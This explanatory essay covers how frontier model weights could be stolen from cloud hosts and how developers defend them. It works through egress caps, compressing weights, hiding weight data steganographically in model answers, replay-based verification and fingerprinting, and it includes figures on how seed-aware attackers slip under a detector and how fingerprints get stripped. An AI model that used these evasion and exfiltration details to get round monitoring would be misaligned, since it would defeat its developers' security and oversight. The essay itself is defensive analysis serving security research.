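Outsiders know little about who can reach the weights at large cloud companies. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the question in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google hosted Claude, and Microsoft was about to. Habryka argued that a team with an executive's backing at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He guessed there was a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would try to steal a competitor's weights this way within a year.

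Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied the same protections in its partners' clouds as everywhere else. A colleague added that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. That answers only part of the objection, because a technician can have physical access to a server without permission to read its contents. Anthropic's policy also excluded "sophisticated insiders", and the two sides disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff could count as insiders.

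### Fewer people and encrypted memory

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines handle the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include two-party authorisation. An employee can access the weights only if a second employee approves the request. Anthropic also controls which programs can run on employees' computers and how engineers change its systems. These measures slow research, and they apply to a cloud company's staff only if that company adopts them too.

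Confidential computing protects the weights from the people who run the server. It uses chips that keep a program and its data in a protected area, which the operating system and its administrators cannot read. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. When the server starts, the chip computes a short code from the software it has loaded and signs the code with a secret the manufacturer built into it. The developer's system sends the key only if the signature is valid and the code matches that of the approved software. The server then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

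Confidential computing suits a private installation particularly well, because the developer can withhold the key if the customer has altered the software. But a flaw in the approved software could still expose the weights, and chip makers do not promise to stop every attacker who can open the machine and probe its circuits. Confidential computing also does not restrict what data the approved software sends out, so a provider still needs to monitor the server's outgoing traffic.

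### A limit on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, and Anthropic takes advantage of this by limiting the rate at which data can leave its systems. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before the company noticed.

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so that a full copy takes up 2 terabytes. In a preview, 150 partners each draw 100 million tokens a day, and each token takes about 4 bytes:

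150 × 100,000,000 × 4 bytes = 60 gigabytes a day

If the provider caps outgoing data at that level, a full copy needs at least:

2,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 days

A thief could work that fast only by using the whole allowance, which would stop the partners' answers, and they would notice at once. A thief trying to avoid notice would use only the spare capacity. Traffic varies, so the provider might set the cap 20 per cent above average traffic. That would leave 12 gigabytes a day spare, and the theft would take about 167 days. The cap also has to cover every other way out. The provider has to lift it when copying the weights to a new data centre, and a thief may wait for such a transfer.

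At general availability, the same model might produce a trillion tokens, or 4 terabytes, a day. A full copy of the weights would then equal about half a day's normal traffic, so a simple cap on outgoing traffic would no longer protect them.

Thieves can also shrink the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that a thief could make them 16 to 100 times smaller. Companies that compress a model for everyday use need it to run well immediately, whereas a thief can repair a damaged copy with further training. The estimate starts from weights stored at two bytes each, so the reduction for the one-byte weights in the example is 8 to 50 times. That would shrink the copy to between 250 and 40 gigabytes and cut the time needed to send it from 33 days to between about 4 days and 16 hours.

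The lower end of the range has better support. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed slightly less but retrained on a twentieth as much text, dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent. The case for compression beyond 100 times rests partly on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed little when compressed, but the researchers did not fully test its abilities. Nobody knows how well a stolen frontier model would recover from compression. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, but this made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

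*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that the provider can use compression too, because ordinary text compresses very well and compressed answers fit under a tighter cap. If the partners' answers shrank to a quarter of their size, the cap could fall to 15 gigabytes a day, and the 40-gigabyte copy would take nearly three days. The paper also proposes a stricter design in which the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the customer.

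### Hiding weights in answers

If the provider inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything that is not an answer, a thief who controls the server has to hide the weights inside answers. The thief also needs accounts that receive them. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c the fraction left after compression, E the data sent to each account per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They put s at no more than a tenth for text.

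In the preview, a thief who controls one partner's account receives 400 megabytes of answers a day and can hide about 40 megabytes of the weights in them. At that rate, a full copy would take 137 years, and even the smallest compressed copy would take 1,000 days. Keeping the vetted group small therefore helps protect the weights as well as limiting access to the model, because a thief has few places to send the data.

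Brown and colleagues imagine a thief with 200,000 fake accounts on a public service with 100 million daily users, where each user receives ten pages of text a day. Stealing a model of 1.8 trillion two-byte parameters would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days if the thief compressed it to 1/32 of its size. If each user also received one image a day, stealing the compressed copy would take less than four days, because images are much larger than text. A provider can reduce this risk by separating the machines that generate images and sound from those that hold the language model's weights.

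### Replaying the answers

To find data hidden in a server's answers, a provider can check that the model would have given those answers. The model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed, so a second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. The provider isolates this second server from the first and uses it to recheck a random sample of answers. It reads each finished answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than writing it.

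The two servers sometimes produce different tokens because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98 per cent of tokens still matched, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives. A thief can encode the weights in the choice between these alternatives, but can hide far less data this way than in an unchecked answer.

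Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much room is left. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. They put the rate of false alarms at under 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. By their estimate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends about that much each day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Applied to the example, the same limit gives these times:

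| Service and defence | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed to 250 GB | Compressed to 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, cap only | 33 days | 4 days | 16 hours |
| Preview, cap and replay | 18 years | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| General availability, cap only | 12 hours | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| General availability, cap and replay | 100 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |

These are the shortest possible times, for a thief who can use every answer. They assume that the checking server is trustworthy, that the thief does not know which answers it will check, and that the weights cannot leave another way, such as on a drive that someone carries out.

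Turning the check into a usable alarm proved harder. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 rule on four models, setting the alarm to go off at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. It went off for nearly all honest traffic and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. The test was severe, because Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens, but it shows that operators could not use the rule as published.

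Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence across answers. Their method gives more weight to a mismatch where the winning token had a clear lead, because rounding seldom explains such a mismatch. They set the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the traffic stays like the honest traffic used to set up the test. The method caught every attack by a thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

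A thief who knows the seed can alter only tokens that were almost tied. The method caught every such attack on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none on another at 0.030. It did worst on the two models that use only some of their weights for each token, although the researchers warn that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. The tests stopped after 250 answers, so longer monitoring might catch more.

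At a trillion tokens a day, 0.030 bits per token comes to about 3.8 gigabytes daily. A thief who received all of it would need nearly a year and a half to get the full copy, but under 11 days to get the smallest compressed one. At the preview's 15 billion tokens a day, the smallest copy would take almost two years.

Replaying answers also shows whether a cloud host is serving the model it promised. A host could save money by running a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues could tell such a version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or within two tokens if the host also sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations. Cryptographic proofs would give more certainty, but they take many minutes per token. None of these checks would reveal whether the host was also running a copy of the weights somewhere else.

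### Recognising a stolen copy

An owner can fingerprint a model by training it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. If a suspicious model gives the same reply, the owner has good evidence that it descends from the original. The owner can run this test through an API, without access to the suspicious model's weights. A thief will probably change the weights, if only to adapt the model or make it cheaper to run, so a fingerprint is useful only if it survives those changes.

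Researchers disagree about how well planted fingerprints last. *DNF* (2026) compared two older methods after two short rounds of further training. None of the secret prompts for Chain&Hash still worked, while all of those for Instructional Fingerprinting did. *KinGuard* (2026) also found that training erased Chain&Hash, but it called a version of Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. *KinGuard* used different training data, and much more of it, which may explain the difference. Each paper was also promoting its own new method.

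*DNF* and *KinGuard* also report conflicting results on merging, which combines the weights of two models with the same architecture and can dilute a fingerprint. Instructional Fingerprinting held up well in *DNF* but faded quickly in *KinGuard*. *KinGuard*'s own fingerprint still worked almost every time after four kinds of merging. *ForgetMark* (2026) plants a fingerprint by making the model forget chosen facts. This fingerprint resists merging, but the model gradually relearns the facts as training continues. For a stolen closed model, surviving further training matters more than surviving merging, because a thief would have trouble finding a second model with the same architecture.

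Natural fingerprints can identify a stolen model even if its owner did not prepare for a theft. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts that bring out a model's existing preferences between particular words. The method recognised 88 to 98 per cent of the further-trained or rounded descendants of two open models, and wrongly matched at most 0.6 per cent of unrelated models. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity inside the models, and correctly traced a model merged from three others. This comparison requires the suspect model's weights, which a thief who offers only hosted access will not hand over.

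Brown and colleagues marked a model's weights by making tiny changes to one layer. The changes encode 128 bits, enough to record when and on which server that copy was running. Eight bits would be enough to tell 150 private installations apart, so a developer could identify whose copy had leaked. The whole message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the researchers did not try to remove it deliberately. Compressing the weights to about one bit each would disturb them far more than that training did.

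Deliberate removal is a serious problem for fingerprints in general. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that several published methods fail against someone who tries to defeat them. Even a perfect fingerprint is useful only if investigators can test the suspected copy. A criminal who sells access to a stolen model has to expose it to customers, but an intelligence service can use one for years without letting any outsider send it a prompt.

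### RAND's five levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, the report identified 38 ways of attacking weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then proposed five security levels, which build up according to the attacker a system could probably stop:

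- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions;
- SL5: most of the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority.

No developer had to meet the proposed levels, but they gave the industry a common vocabulary. Rinberg and colleagues, for example, designed their check to help a system move from SL3 to SL4. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind a model. An employee can give that away in a short conversation, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent.

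Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for all developers whose models reach certain dangerous abilities. One such ability is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but does not promise to reach SL4 if other developers do not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning: if it met the most costly commitments while competitors did not, it might fall behind, which it thinks would make the world less safe.

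Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights against non-state attackers, and in 2025 it expressly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. Its security commitments therefore largely exclude foreign military-intelligence services, the users Lutnick named in his June letter.
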